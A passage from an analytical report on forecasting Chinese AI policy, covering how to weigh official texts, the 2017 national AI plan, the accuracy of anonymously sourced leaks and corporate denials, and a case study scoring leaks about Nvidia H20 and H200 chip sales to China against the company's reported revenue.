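The restriction and reversal counts are small enough for rare errors to distort them. If the model wrongly labelled one in every thousand unrelated pairs as a restriction, those errors would account for about 61 of the 86 restrictions it counted. The researchers read ten of the model's most confident detections in a separate set of newer government documents and judged eight clearly correct. One of the other two came from a website that had reposted a repealed document with a later date, which made the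 old policy look like the new one.

Human readers also struggle with these labels. Two experts independently labelled 119 pairs and agreed on 76% of them. But they agreed on only seven of the 20 pairs that both labelled as a continuation, an expansion or a restriction, which is about what choosing among the three at random would have given. Reversals were easier to label because documents often contain an explicit repeal.

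The two experts scored 0.53 for agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the trained model scored 0.52 against the expert labels. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 0.3 without special training. All four date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Chang and colleagues also point out that all 18 reversals occurred under Xi. But the Xi era has 91 times as many pairs as the Hu era. At the Xi-era rate, the expected number of reversals under Hu is only 0.2, so finding none doesn't show whether the two governments differ.

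The counts depend heavily on which documents the researchers had. Jilin province supplies more than a quarter of the provincial pairs, and the model found a change in only 0.5% of them, compared with 15.5% in Anhui. The collection also leaves out classified documents and unpublished Party material. If a ministry privately told AI companies to stop releasing their models, the order would not appear in the data. The method also only compares texts with each other, so it cannot show whether officials carried them out.

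### Who issued the text

Central documents change AI policy more often than provincial ones do. The model detected a change in 9.7% of document pairs when the later document came from the national level, 7.6% when it came from a ministry, and 1.6% when it came from a province. In the 1940s, Hans Speier, who ran the German section of the wartime unit, was already requiring his analysts to distinguish texts by their level of authority.

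The table gives a rough ranking of Chinese texts, from most to least authoritative.

| Text | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|
| Speech by the top leader | A direction that officials are expected to follow, often with no date, budget or responsible ministry |
| Party decision | Goals for the Party members who run ministries and provinces, who usually work out the means |
| State Council plan | Follow-up work by ministries, sometimes with targets and named agencies |
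| Ministry draft | Nothing yet, since the ministry can still change or abandon it |
| Spokesperson's reply | The government's public position on that day |

A law or ministry rule in force is different because companies must obey it, even though a speech by Xi carries more political weight.

The most authoritative text is often not the most useful for a forecast. In his October 2017 speech to the Party Congress, Xi mentioned AI as a way to raise economic productivity. That was good evidence that support for AI would last for years, but a foreign company could not have used it to predict which products would need a licence. A ministry draft can include that detail, although it has much less authority and may never take effect. So a forecaster should give more weight to speeches and Party decisions for questions that cover several years, and to ministry texts for questions about a particular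 rule in the next few months.

A document's rank is also a poor guide to how much it changes policy. China lifted zero-COVID through a "notice" from a coordinating group under the State Council, with a title about "further optimizing" the existing measures.

The ranking is of little help with texts whose main purpose is to signal. The premier's annual work report to the national legislature reviews the past year and lists tasks for the next. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) explains that people study the report closely because it normally sets the growth target. The report first mentioned artificial intelligence in 2017, a few months before the State Council published a national AI plan.

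### The 2017 AI plan and its foreign readers

The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry producing 1 trillion yuan (about US$150 billion) a year and related industries producing ten times as much. Many foreign readers took it as the start of a centrally directed campaign to overtake the United States.

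Ding argued that they had misread the plan. It confirmed that AI had become a national priority, but much of its content came from earlier policies. A five-year plan for emerging industries had already listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks, and several ministries had issued a three-year AI plan in 2016. In February 2017 the government added AI to its list of scientific "megaprojects", which receive substantial funding, and in June the city of Tianjin announced a US$5 billion AI fund. Someone who dated China's AI push from July 2017 would have missed these earlier signs, which made the plan predictable.

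Ding also argued that ministries, local governments, companies and laboratories were pursuing their own interests under the plan, rather than acting as a single body on orders from the top. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) had made a similar point within two weeks of the plan's release. Triolo and Webster thought the declining Ministry of Science and Technology was behind the plan and was using AI to stay relevant. The plan gave the ministry a new office to promote the plan. Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus, with many wishes and little about how to achieve them, and thought some phrases were there only "to soothe ruffled feathers" in the bureaucracy.

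An analyst who treats every sentence of such a plan as a decision will therefore forecast too many policies. But Creemers also warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, because officials had used political capital to draft it and would put considerable resources into carrying it out. Later events supported this warning. By March 2018 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had issued its own action plan for 2018–2020, with specific goals for products such as connected cars and service robots, and had brought in 30 leading companies to help develop the indicators.

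Foreign readers also judged China's strength from a plan that described its ambitions. Ding built an index of AI potential from four components: chips, data, research and the commercial industry. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and the two countries would have tied only if data had counted more than four times as much as each of the other components. Ding called the index a first attempt, and its figures are from 2018, but they showed how far China then was from the plan's goals.

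The government admitted some of these weaknesses in the plan itself, including that China had produced no major original results in AI and lagged in high-performance chips. Like "mild" in the cheap-talk example, these admissions went against the government's interest, so they were more informative than the promises of leadership around them.

Ding also corrected the belief that hardly anyone in China was discussing AI safety and ethics. A book from Tencent's research institute had called for "strong regulations" on AI, although other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such calls. The State Council plan also called for laws, regulations and ethical norms. Readers who focused on the race with the United States had less reason to expect the regulation the plan announced.

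The plan's numerical targets also have problems, though they look easier to score than its slogans. The plan set a target of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry in 2020. Using a market research firm's estimate of the industry's size in 2017, Ding calculated that this meant tenfold growth in three years, but he warned that the State Council might have started from a different figure. The boundary between the core industry and related ones was also unclear, so there was no clear way to test whether the target had been met.

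## How often anonymously sourced reports come true

Researchers can test leaked reports much as George tested the wartime inferences, by collecting many and checking each against what happened. Policy leaks are hard to check because a ministry can drop a plan without ever admitting it had one. Newspaper reports that a company may be bought are easier, because researchers can see whether anyone then made a public bid.

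Ahern and Sosyura (2015), in *Rumor Has It*, collected 501 merger rumours that the press published between 2000 and 2011. They traced each rumour to the first article to report it, so a rumour that twenty papers repeated counted once. Unnamed sources were behind 92% of these first articles. The share of rumours that came true depends heavily on what counts as coming true.

| Test | Share of rumours that passed |
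|---|---|
| Somebody bid for the company within a year | 33.3% |
| Somebody bid within six months | 27.5% |
| Somebody bid within one month | 15.8% |
| The article named the right bidder | 15% |
| The article named the right bidder, who bid within one month | 8.4% |

About half the articles behind the one-third figure only speculated that a merger might happen. Ahern and Sosyura give an older example, a 1993 front-page story in the Seattle Times about whether General Electric could buy Boeing. The newspaper acknowledged that GE's chairman had not said he wanted to buy Boeing, but reported that he "appears to covet Boeing". GE never made a bid. An analyst should not apply the one-third figure to a story in which three people describe a meeting they attended.

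A report that is usually wrong can still be strong evidence. Suppose 3% of comparable companies receive a takeover bid in a given year. A rumour that raises the chance to 33% moves the odds from 3:97 to about 1:2, a likelihood ratio of 16. But suppose a ministry has already put a rule on its work plan, and 40% of such rules appear within a year. A type of leak that comes true only a third of the time would then be a reason to lower the forecast.

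### What the accurate reports had in common

Ahern and Sosyura also estimated how much each feature of an article changed the odds of a bid, holding some other features fixed. The figures below are their coefficients converted into multipliers.

| Feature | Odds of a bid multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Article says the companies are in talks, rather than speculating | 3.7 |
| Article says talks are preliminary, rather than speculating | 2.1 |
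| Article states a price | 1.9 |
| One more article on the rumour appears the same day | 1.2 |
| Article mentions one more possible bidder | 1.1 |
| One more hedging word ("maybe", "perhaps") per hundred words | 0.4 |
| A reporter on the story has a journalism degree | 3.2 |
| A reporter on the story specialises in the industry | 1.8 |
| The target has one of the world's most valuable brands | 0.6 |

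The evidence is weaker for the last two rows. The multipliers for reporters and brands come from separate tests, so an analyst can't simply multiply everything in the table together.

By the same test's estimates, if a speculative merger article with no price has a 20% chance of coming true, a similar article reporting that the companies are in talks has a 48% chance, and one that also states a price has a 65% chance. In a policy leak, the nearest equivalent to the stage of the talks is whether the state "is considering" or "has ordered" a measure, and the nearest equivalent to a price is a detail such as a compute threshold or a start date. The merger figures are a reason to take these features seriously, but the multipliers shouldn't be used in a forecast about a Chinese ministry.

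Anonymity made no clear difference to whether a report came true, but the comparison is weak because only about 40 of the 501 articles named their source. Investors seem to have trusted unnamed sources more, since share prices rose more after anonymous stories than after similar ones with a named source.

The articles on famous companies were less accurate, and Ahern and Sosyura think newspapers accept weaker stories when many people will want to read them. If the same is true of technology reporting, a leak about Nvidia or DeepSeek deserves a little more doubt than one about an obscure cooling equipment supplier.

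### The reporter and the outlet

The reporter's record was a better guide to accuracy than the newspaper's. At the Wall Street Journal, 62.5% of Dennis Berman's 24 scoops came true, compared with 23% of a colleague's 13. A newspaper's age, circulation and ownership did not predict accuracy.

Some outlets had very different records. Bloomberg was right about eight of its ten rumours, the Wall Street Journal about 61 of 158, and Reuters, which broke the July 2026 story on Chinese model exports, about five of 26. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record lowers Bloomberg's rate from 80% to 75% and raises Reuters' from 19% to 21%. The gap is still large, but it may reflect what each outlet chose to publish. An agency that reports early speculation will be wrong more often than one that waits until lawyers are drafting the contract, even if its reporters are just as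 careful. These figures are also at least 15 years old and come from merger coverage, so they should barely affect how much an analyst trusts either agency on AI policy.

Repetition on social media is weak evidence that a report is true. Susan Shu and co-authors found that merger rumours with a high volume of tweets were no more likely to come true than others, according to Boston College. Same-day press coverage did predict accuracy in Ahern and Sosyura's data, perhaps because some of those newsrooms had their own sources, which people who retweet a story usually lack.

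### Denials from Chinese companies

Since January 2007, China's securities regulator has required listed companies to respond publicly to widespread rumours that could move their share price. A company must describe the rumour and state the facts, and its directors risk fines or a ban from the market if it doesn't. *Rumor and Clarification*, by Li, Walsh and colleagues, matched 2,229 of these responses, issued between 2007 and 2022, with the rumours that prompted them, and classed about 86% of the rumours as false.

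That is a much worse record than the merger rumours have, but the two figures measure different things. Ahern and Sosyura checked whether a bid followed, while Li and colleagues relied on the company's announcement, so their 86% is the share of rumours that companies called false. The share of accurate rumours would rise from 14% to about 23% if one denial in ten was untrue, and to about 36%, slightly higher than for mergers, if one in four was. Li and colleagues' sample also leaves out rumours that companies never answered, and almost half of it came from social media, where favourable rumours were especially unreliable.

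An analyst needs to know how often denials are false, which requires following each denied rumour for a year or more. If a company denied merger talks in March and announced the merger in June, its denial would count as false. It would not count if the company had denied only "signing an agreement" while it was still negotiating, although many readers would feel misled.

Governments also issue false denials, and Wang and Huang (2020) write in *When “Fake News” Becomes Real* that news denied by governments often turns out to be true. In their survey experiment in China, official denials reduced people's belief in the news. A forecaster can't turn "often" into a likelihood ratio, though, because it isn't a rate. The 86% is no guide to how honest a ministry's denials are, because the rule that punishes companies for misleading the market doesn't cover ministries.

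Some denials are worth believing. Caixin's *DeepSeek Becomes Subject and Source of Market Misinformation* (2025) reported in February 2025 that a twelfth mainland-listed company had denied working with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. People had posted false claims of partnerships online, DeepSeek's chatbot had repeated them, and its answers had led to more false posts. An investor who asked the chatbot to confirm a rumour might therefore have been given the same rumour again. The companies had reason to want the claims to be true, since such claims were pushing up share prices, but they denied them anyway.

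### Insiders and the Party press

Alice Miller spent 18 years in the US government and edited the journal *China Leadership Monitor*. In *Analysing the Chinese Leadership in an Era of Sex, Money and Power* (2018), she argued that analysts had come to rely too much on Beijing rumours and on Hong Kong magazines that specialised in them. The magazines' accounts of the same episode often differed in basic facts, and some were demonstrably false. The accounts might contain some truth, but readers usually couldn't tell it from the inventions.

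Miller also doubted that the magazines' sources could know what they claimed to. Many seemed to be friends, relatives and acquaintances among low- and mid-level officials. She noted that rumours about the president circulate widely among officials in Washington, but very few know what happens in the Oval Office. She had learned to assume that contacts who claimed to know what was going on in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound, did not know, and that those who declined to talk probably did.

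She preferred official media because their source is never in doubt. An article in the People's Daily may be untrue, but the Party controls the newspaper, so the article is evidence of a political choice. From 1964, Chinese media always listed the "four modernizations" in the same order, with agriculture first. In February 1981 they suddenly began listing industry first. Nobody explained the change, but the consistency of the new order showed that it was deliberate.

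Analysts who rely on insiders can answer that official texts appear too late. Miller's own account of Chinese publishing supports them, because it describes restricted internal publications as carrying officials' arguments before a decision and the public media as explaining the decision afterwards. Someone who reads only the public media may therefore not learn of a rule while the ministry is still debating it. Miller also acknowledges that analysts value access to insiders because they seem free of censorship and give a realistic picture of how Chinese politics works.

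She gives no count of how often either kind of source was right. Her criticism concerns reports about the top leaders and applies less well to a leak about an AI rule. A government-relations manager whom a ministry has called in to discuss export limits may know nothing about Xi Jinping's views but can accurately report what officials proposed at the meeting.

### Scoring a leadership line-up

A better test of Miller's claim would use the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. The Party reveals the committee's members on a known occasion every five years, so a scorer can check each newspaper's final predicted list name by name.

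The scorer must also work out how many names an outsider would get right. In 2017 the committee had seven seats. Under the customary retirement age of 68, Xi Jinping and Li Keqiang could stay and the other five had to leave. Eleven other members of the Politburo were young enough for promotion and had not been expelled from the Party. All five newcomers came from those eleven. Someone who listed Xi, Li and five of the eleven at random would on average get just over four of the seven names right, so a newspaper that got five right would have shown little sign of inside knowledge.

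In 2012 the Party cut the Politburo Standing Committee from nine seats to seven, so any newspaper that still listed nine names had two extra guesses. In 2022 the Party broke its custom that leaders could stay at 67 but retired at 68. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang left at 67, while Xi stayed at 69. A report that predicted those two departures would deserve far more credit than one that correctly named Xi.

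### Rules of thumb without a count behind them

Ahern and Sosyura did not test several features that matter in policy leaks. The rules below are reasonable, but they are working rules without multipliers.

More sources should make a report more reliable, provided they learned of the plan separately. Checking which claims each source supports also helps. Only one of the three sources in the July 2026 Reuters story mentioned the national security offence, so that claim deserved less confidence than the rest.

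A source's position matters because it limits what the source could have seen. "A person who attended the meeting" is a better source than "a person familiar with the matter", and an official drafting a rule is a better source on its wording than either. Seniority doesn't guarantee knowledge, since a vice-minister for trade may know less about a rule on model releases than the junior lawyer writing it.

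A reporter who has seen a document can usually give exact terms, such as which models need a licence and which office will issue it. These details make the report easier to check and to remember accurately. But a genuine document may be an old draft, or one of several that officials are considering, so the analyst should look for its date and any sign that a minister approved it.

The analyst should also ask who gains from the story. If a chipmaker's employees say that Beijing is about to ban a foreign competitor's chips, the report may be true, but they had a reason to pass it on even if the evidence for it was weak.

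### Why a simple count misleads

A leaked report can stop the policy it describes. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports 100 planned rules, 60 of which ministries would have issued if the plans hadn't leaked. Companies read the reports and successfully lobby ministries to drop 20 of those 60, so only 40 are issued. A forecaster estimating whether the next reported rule will be issued should use 40%. But the newspaper was right about the plan every time, so 40% would badly understate how far to trust its report that a minister has already signed an order.

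Merger rumours have a similar problem, because Ahern and Sosyura counted a report of real talks as inaccurate if the talks collapsed before anyone made a bid. They could not observe those collapses, so they looked at public bids that were later withdrawn. Bids for well-known companies were no more likely to be withdrawn than other bids, which suggests that failed talks don't explain why rumours about well-known companies were less accurate. This comparison does not show how many of the 334 "inaccurate" rumours described real talks.

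Vague reports can hardly turn out false. "Beijing plans closer oversight of AI" will come true within a year on almost any reading, so an outlet that publishes many such stories will look very accurate. A scorer should leave these reports out of the accuracy rate but record how many there were.

Regulations also differ from mergers in ways that affect how many reports count as true. A bidder for a listed company has to make a public offer to its shareholders, but a ministry can telephone five AI developers with an instruction and publish nothing. Any test that requires a published rule would count a true report of that instruction as false. Whether a company received a bid is also a yes-or-no question, whereas a ministry can issue a weaker rule than the one it discussed.

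### Building a scorecard for AI leaks

An analyst can avoid many of these problems by recording each report on the day it appears, before anyone knows the outcome. In an invented example, a news agency reports on 1 March that country A's technology ministry is considering licences for AI models sold abroad.

| Item | Entry on 1 March |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ministry will require a licence to export some AI models |
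| Stage | Under consideration |
| Sources | Two company employees who attended a meeting; no document |
| Test for the plan | A draft, an official's confirmation or a second report with separate sources |
| Test for the rule | A binding text that requires a licence for at least one type of model |
| Deadlines | Six months and twelve months |
| Forecast | 30% within twelve months |

The two tests separate the newspaper's accuracy from what happens to the policy. If the ministry publishes a draft in May and abandons it in October, the report passes the first test but fails the second. Later stories that cite the same agency go into the same entry, as they did in Ahern and Sosyura's count. A second analyst should judge the outcome without seeing the forecast, because the person who wrote "30%" may read an ambiguous rule in favor of their own forecast.

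The scorecard also needs proposals that never leaked, because a likelihood ratio depends on them. An analyst could list every AI rule mentioned in the ministry's published plans, consultations and expert drafts from a given year, then mark which ones leaked and which ones the ministry issued.

For years, the analyst will have only a small number of reports to score. If 18 of the first 30 come true, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Splitting those 30 reports by outlet, stage and type of source would leave only a few in each group. The analyst should therefore begin with one comparison, between reports that a government is considering a rule and reports that it has ordered one. This comparison comes first because the stage of the talks made more difference than any other feature of merger articles.

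## What companies do: purchases, filings and the case of Nvidia chips in China

Companies often provide the clearest outcomes against which to check leaks. A ministry can tell companies not to buy a foreign chip without publishing the instruction, but the seller still has to report its revenue. Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, has offered China two main products under US export controls. The H20 is a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market. The H200 is much stronger, and Washington barred its export to China until December 2025. During 2025 and 2026, unnamed sources made several claims about which of these chips Beijing would let in, and Nvidia's accounts can be used to test them.

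### Reading the records

Listed companies report their revenue every quarter, and executives who mislead investors risk lawsuits and prosecution, so a sales figure is harder to fake than a ministry's reply to a reporter. But sales figures are published late. Nvidia's third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 25 October 2026 and the company published its results on 17 November, so a sale on the quarter's first day took 16 weeks to appear. The buyers' accounts are less useful, because ByteDance is private and the capital spending totals for Alibaba and Tencent do not show which chips they bought.

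Customs statistics usually come out monthly, but they sort goods into broad categories, and the one that includes the H200 also includes many other processors. Mainland China's import figures can also miss American chips that reach a Chinese company's servers in Hong Kong because, as The Standard points out, Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border.

In a teardown, engineers take a product apart and study the structure of its chips to work out who made them and how. In 2023 the Canadian company TechInsights opened a Huawei phone, the Mate 60 Pro, and found a processor that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made with a 7-nanometre process, more advanced than US controls were meant to allow. The teardown proved that SMIC could make such chips, but it could not show how many SMIC threw away for each one that worked, or how much the state had paid towards them.

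Model releases sometimes also reveal what hardware a company has. DeepSeek wrote in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. An analyst could learn from this what DeepSeek owned, but not whether any official had told it what to buy. A sudden run of Chinese models trained on Huawei chips would be just as ambiguous, because it could equally result from a shortage of Nvidia chips or an order from Beijing.

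Chinese universities and agencies also publish procurement notices. A tender states what the buyer wants, and an award names the supplier and the price. A tender is weaker evidence because it doesn't prove that anyone supplied the goods. For example, a Reuters review carried by LexisNexis found that the People's Liberation Army Air Force Medical University had asked for eight Nvidia H200 chips in August 2025.

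### A blacklisted university buys two chips

Procurement awards can be very specific. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xian researches military aircraft and missiles, and the US has had it on an export blacklist since 2001. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the university's management school bought two H200s from a little-known local company in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan. The university's cybersecurity school had also signed two seven-month contracts in January to rent servers with eight H200s each, for fine-tuning and training AI models.

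The January contracts matter most for forecasting policy. A US official testified in late February that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China under the new rules. So unless the servers were abroad, the rented chips had probably reached China some other way. An analyst who took the contracts as a sign that either government had opened the market would have been wrong.

The university paid roughly US$65,000 per chip, while Analytics Insight's *ByteDance Plans $14 Billion NVIDIA H200 Chip Purchase to Expand AI Capacity* gives Nvidia's own price for China as $27,000. A buyer who pays more than double probably has few legal alternatives, but we can't tell from the premium which government is causing the shortage.

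On 12 November, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the purchase. Spokesperson Mao Ning opposed American "overstretching of the concept of national security" and said she was "not aware of the specific situation", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). She would probably have given the same answer if the records had been forged, so her answer is weak evidence of whether they are genuine.

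### Money announced and money spent

Spending records can also correct an exaggerated picture of a rival. In the late 2010s, commentators who relied on official announcements credited the Chinese government with spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. In 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET provisionally estimated public spending on AI research and development at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion for 2018. The estimate is rough, but even its upper end is well below the figures commentators were citing.

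Announced totals mislead because they mix different kinds of money. The figure for a city's AI fund, for example, may be a multi-year target, may include private investors' contributions and may cover company shares or buildings as well as research. Reports of approvals and orders for Nvidia chips in China were similarly misleading, because they ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of chips while sales stayed close to zero.

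### The H20 in 2025

From April 2025 Nvidia needed a US licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the US government began granting licences in July. In August unnamed sources told reporters that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the chip. The same month, Fortune (2025) reported that a few Chinese customers had licences but that Nvidia had recorded no H20 revenue from China in the latest quarter.

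Nvidia told investors it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if the political problems eased. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls. A forecast of low sales based on the August leaks would have been correct.

In September the Financial Times reported that a Chinese regulator had told companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, including one designed for China after the H20. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian neither confirmed nor denied the report. According to AllMind's summary, *China says it is willing to maintain dialogue*, he opposed discriminatory practices and offered to talk about keeping supply chains stable.

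The sales figure doesn't prove that officials gave the instruction. Nvidia blamed both politics and growing competition in the Chinese market, and by then Huawei had chips that rivalled the H20. Even without instructions, a Chinese company might have decided that the H20 was not worth the risk of another American ban. The H200 is a better test because Huawei had nothing close to it, so buyers had much less commercial reason to hold back.

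### Two leaks in two weeks

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Within days David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was rejecting the chip. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) notes that he was citing news reports, so his statement was circular reporting, though it looked like confirmation from the American government.

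The US published its licensing rules on 13 January 2026. The next day, anonymous sources told Reuters that Beijing had ordered customs agents to block H200s at the border, according to Trivium China's *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026). MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes market news, reported that officials had also told technology companies to avoid buying the chips unless absolutely necessary, and had given no formal explanation. Some analysts thought the block was a bargaining move. Fintool quotes Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group, who thought Beijing was pushing for bigger American concessions on technology controls.

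On 28 January Reuters seemed to report the opposite. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026) carries the story, in which three people said that China had approved its first H200 imports. Two of them said that the total for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent was more than 400,000 chips and that other companies were queuing for later batches. The industry and commerce ministries had not replied to Reuters when it published the story. Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) took the news as a sign that relations between the United States and China were starting to improve.

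*China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*, The Decoder's fuller version of the report, said the government was still working out the conditions of the approvals. It cited a further source who said the conditions were so restrictive that customers weren't yet turning the approvals into orders. That source's account best matched what happened over the next five months.

Both January leaks could have been accurate. Under a general ban with exceptions for necessary purchases, officials could turn chips away at the border on the 14th and still approve purchases by three favoured companies on the 28th. Readers who thought the second report refuted the first were treating an exception as a change of policy.

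### Three governments' worth of vetoes in one sale

An H200 could legally reach a Chinese buyer only if Washington granted a licence, Beijing permitted the import and Nvidia was willing to ship. A reported sale therefore shows that all three agreed. If there were no sales, at least one of the three may have refused, or no buyer may have wanted the chips on the terms available.

Suppose an analyst gives Washington, Beijing and Nvidia each a 70% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, and assumes that buyers are willing. The chance of a sale is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If no sale follows, the probability that Beijing refused rises only from 30% to 46%, because Washington or Nvidia may have refused.

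Nvidia had planned to start shipping H200 chips to China by mid-February, and Reuters' sources expected first deliveries of 40,000 to 80,000 chips, TrendForce reports. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress of Nvidia's H200 sales to Chinese customers, "My understanding is that none so far," according to Firstpost. His answer was consistent with the January customs leak, but also with slow licensing in Washington.

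By May the evidence pointed more clearly to Beijing as the obstacle to sales. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, and Nvidia had announced in March that it was restarting production for China, which strongly suggests it wanted to sell. Yet Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May that the H200 had generated no revenue in China and that the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed". Trump, returning from a summit with Xi Jinping, told reporters that Beijing had decided against the purchases because it preferred to develop Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

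Trump had an interest in blaming Beijing, and Kress had good reason to be cautious with investors. But the US had granted a licence and Nvidia was willing to sell, so only Beijing's refusal or the buyers' reluctance could explain the lack of sales. The buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million chips by January, which suggests that Beijing was refusing.

### A small allowance in the summer

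On 8 July The Information, a technology news site, cited two unnamed people who said China would let leading AI companies buy a limited number of H200s. Companies would have to state how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The article also reports that Liu Chang, the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, said China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that China opposed turning technology into a weapon.

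Six days later Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He called the quantity "trivial", a description that covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Kessler's department issues the licences, so he was well placed to know. But his testimony was about past shipments, so it did not count against The Information's leaked report about future permission.

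In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Its two sources said that regulators wanted most of each company's licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips kept in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planner, was approving purchases case by case. The chips' destination was also in doubt, and The Next Web headlined its report *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.

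Kress told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, that H200 shipments to "customers based in China" had made up less than 1% of data centre revenue in the quarter to late July. That revenue was $89 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million. In November she reported that, in the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper chip family, which includes the H200, to China.

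Dividing those sums by the price per chip gives a rough number of chips. The table uses two prices, the $27,000 quoted earlier and the figure of about $20,000 in The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, and counts all the revenue as H200 sales.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Chips at $27,000 | Chips at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2026 | under $890 million | under 33,000 | under 45,000 |
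| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | about 89,000 | about 120,000 |
| Both quarters | under $3.3 billion | under 122,000 | under 165,000 |

Both totals are below the 200,000 in The Information's report and far below the 400,000 that Reuters' sources described in January.

### What the accounts could not settle

Nvidia reported sales to China and to "customers based in China", but neither category shows where the chips are running. A ByteDance server in Hong Kong could count in both. Nvidia's accounts therefore support the claim that Beijing allowed some purchases, but they can't show how many chips it let into the mainland.

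They also help interpret a leak about stockpiled chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing to approve their import. At $20,000 each, they would be worth $12 billion, several times Nvidia's reported China sales. If the figure is right, Nvidia can't have counted most of those chips as sold to Chinese customers. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was itself holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for China. China's industry ministry and state planner did not respond to Reuters about the stockpile.

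A company's guidance to investors should be read differently from its past revenue. Nvidia left its chips for China out of its outlook for the next quarter three times, and each time it sold some anyway.

| Outlook given | China sales assumed | Sales that followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | No H20 sales | About $50 million |
| May 2026 | None | Under $890 million |
| August 2026 | None | $2.4 billion |

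Nvidia left China out of its outlook to avoid making a promise it might not be able to keep. An analyst who took the omission as a forecast of zero sales there would have been badly wrong by October.

### Why Nvidia stopped in November

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, again left China out of the outlook and added a new statement: "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China." AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. News coverage offered several explanations, but none came from her.

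Beijing's restrictions alone don't explain why Nvidia's sales stopped, because Beijing had already been withholding large-scale approval throughout the earlier quarter in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips. They would explain it if the companies had used up a fixed allowance. Sales of 122,000 to 165,000 chips would be close to the allowance if Beijing had set it a little below 200,000, but nobody has reported that it ran out.

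Washington may also have prompted the halt. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US had issued new export rules the day before the call, and that Nvidia has a new board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 arrangement, had resigned as chief executive the previous week. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) called the new management clearly more cautious about China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, who spoke only in general terms of national security "making major changes in our marketplace".

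Nvidia also had a commercial reason. Kress had told investors in August that H200 sales were lowering the company's profit margin and that it could not make enough chips to meet demand elsewhere. But both this reason and Beijing's restrictions already existed while the sales were going on.

The change of management and the new American rules both came just before the announcement, so the timing favours these two explanations but doesn't show which is right. AMD, Nvidia's American rival, could provide a better test, since Washington has also approved some AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If AMD keeps selling them, Nvidia probably made its own decision, but if AMD stops too, one of the two governments is the more likely cause.

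When asked about the halt on 18 November, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said China had already stated its position of principle on American chip exports many times, according to Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026). Chinese spokespeople had given nearly the same answer after reports of a ban in September 2025 and of a relaxation in July 2026, so their replies on this question had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

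### Scoring the leaks

The table scores each leak twice, once on what officials decided and once on deliveries.

| Leak | Claim about a decision | Forecast of deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025: officials steer companies away from the H20 | Plausible, never confirmed | Right: about $50 million sold in the next quarter |
| 14 January 2026: customs bars the H200 | Probably right, never confirmed | Right for about five months |
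| 28 January: over 400,000 H200s approved | Unresolved; the conditions were unfinished | Wrong: no revenue by May |
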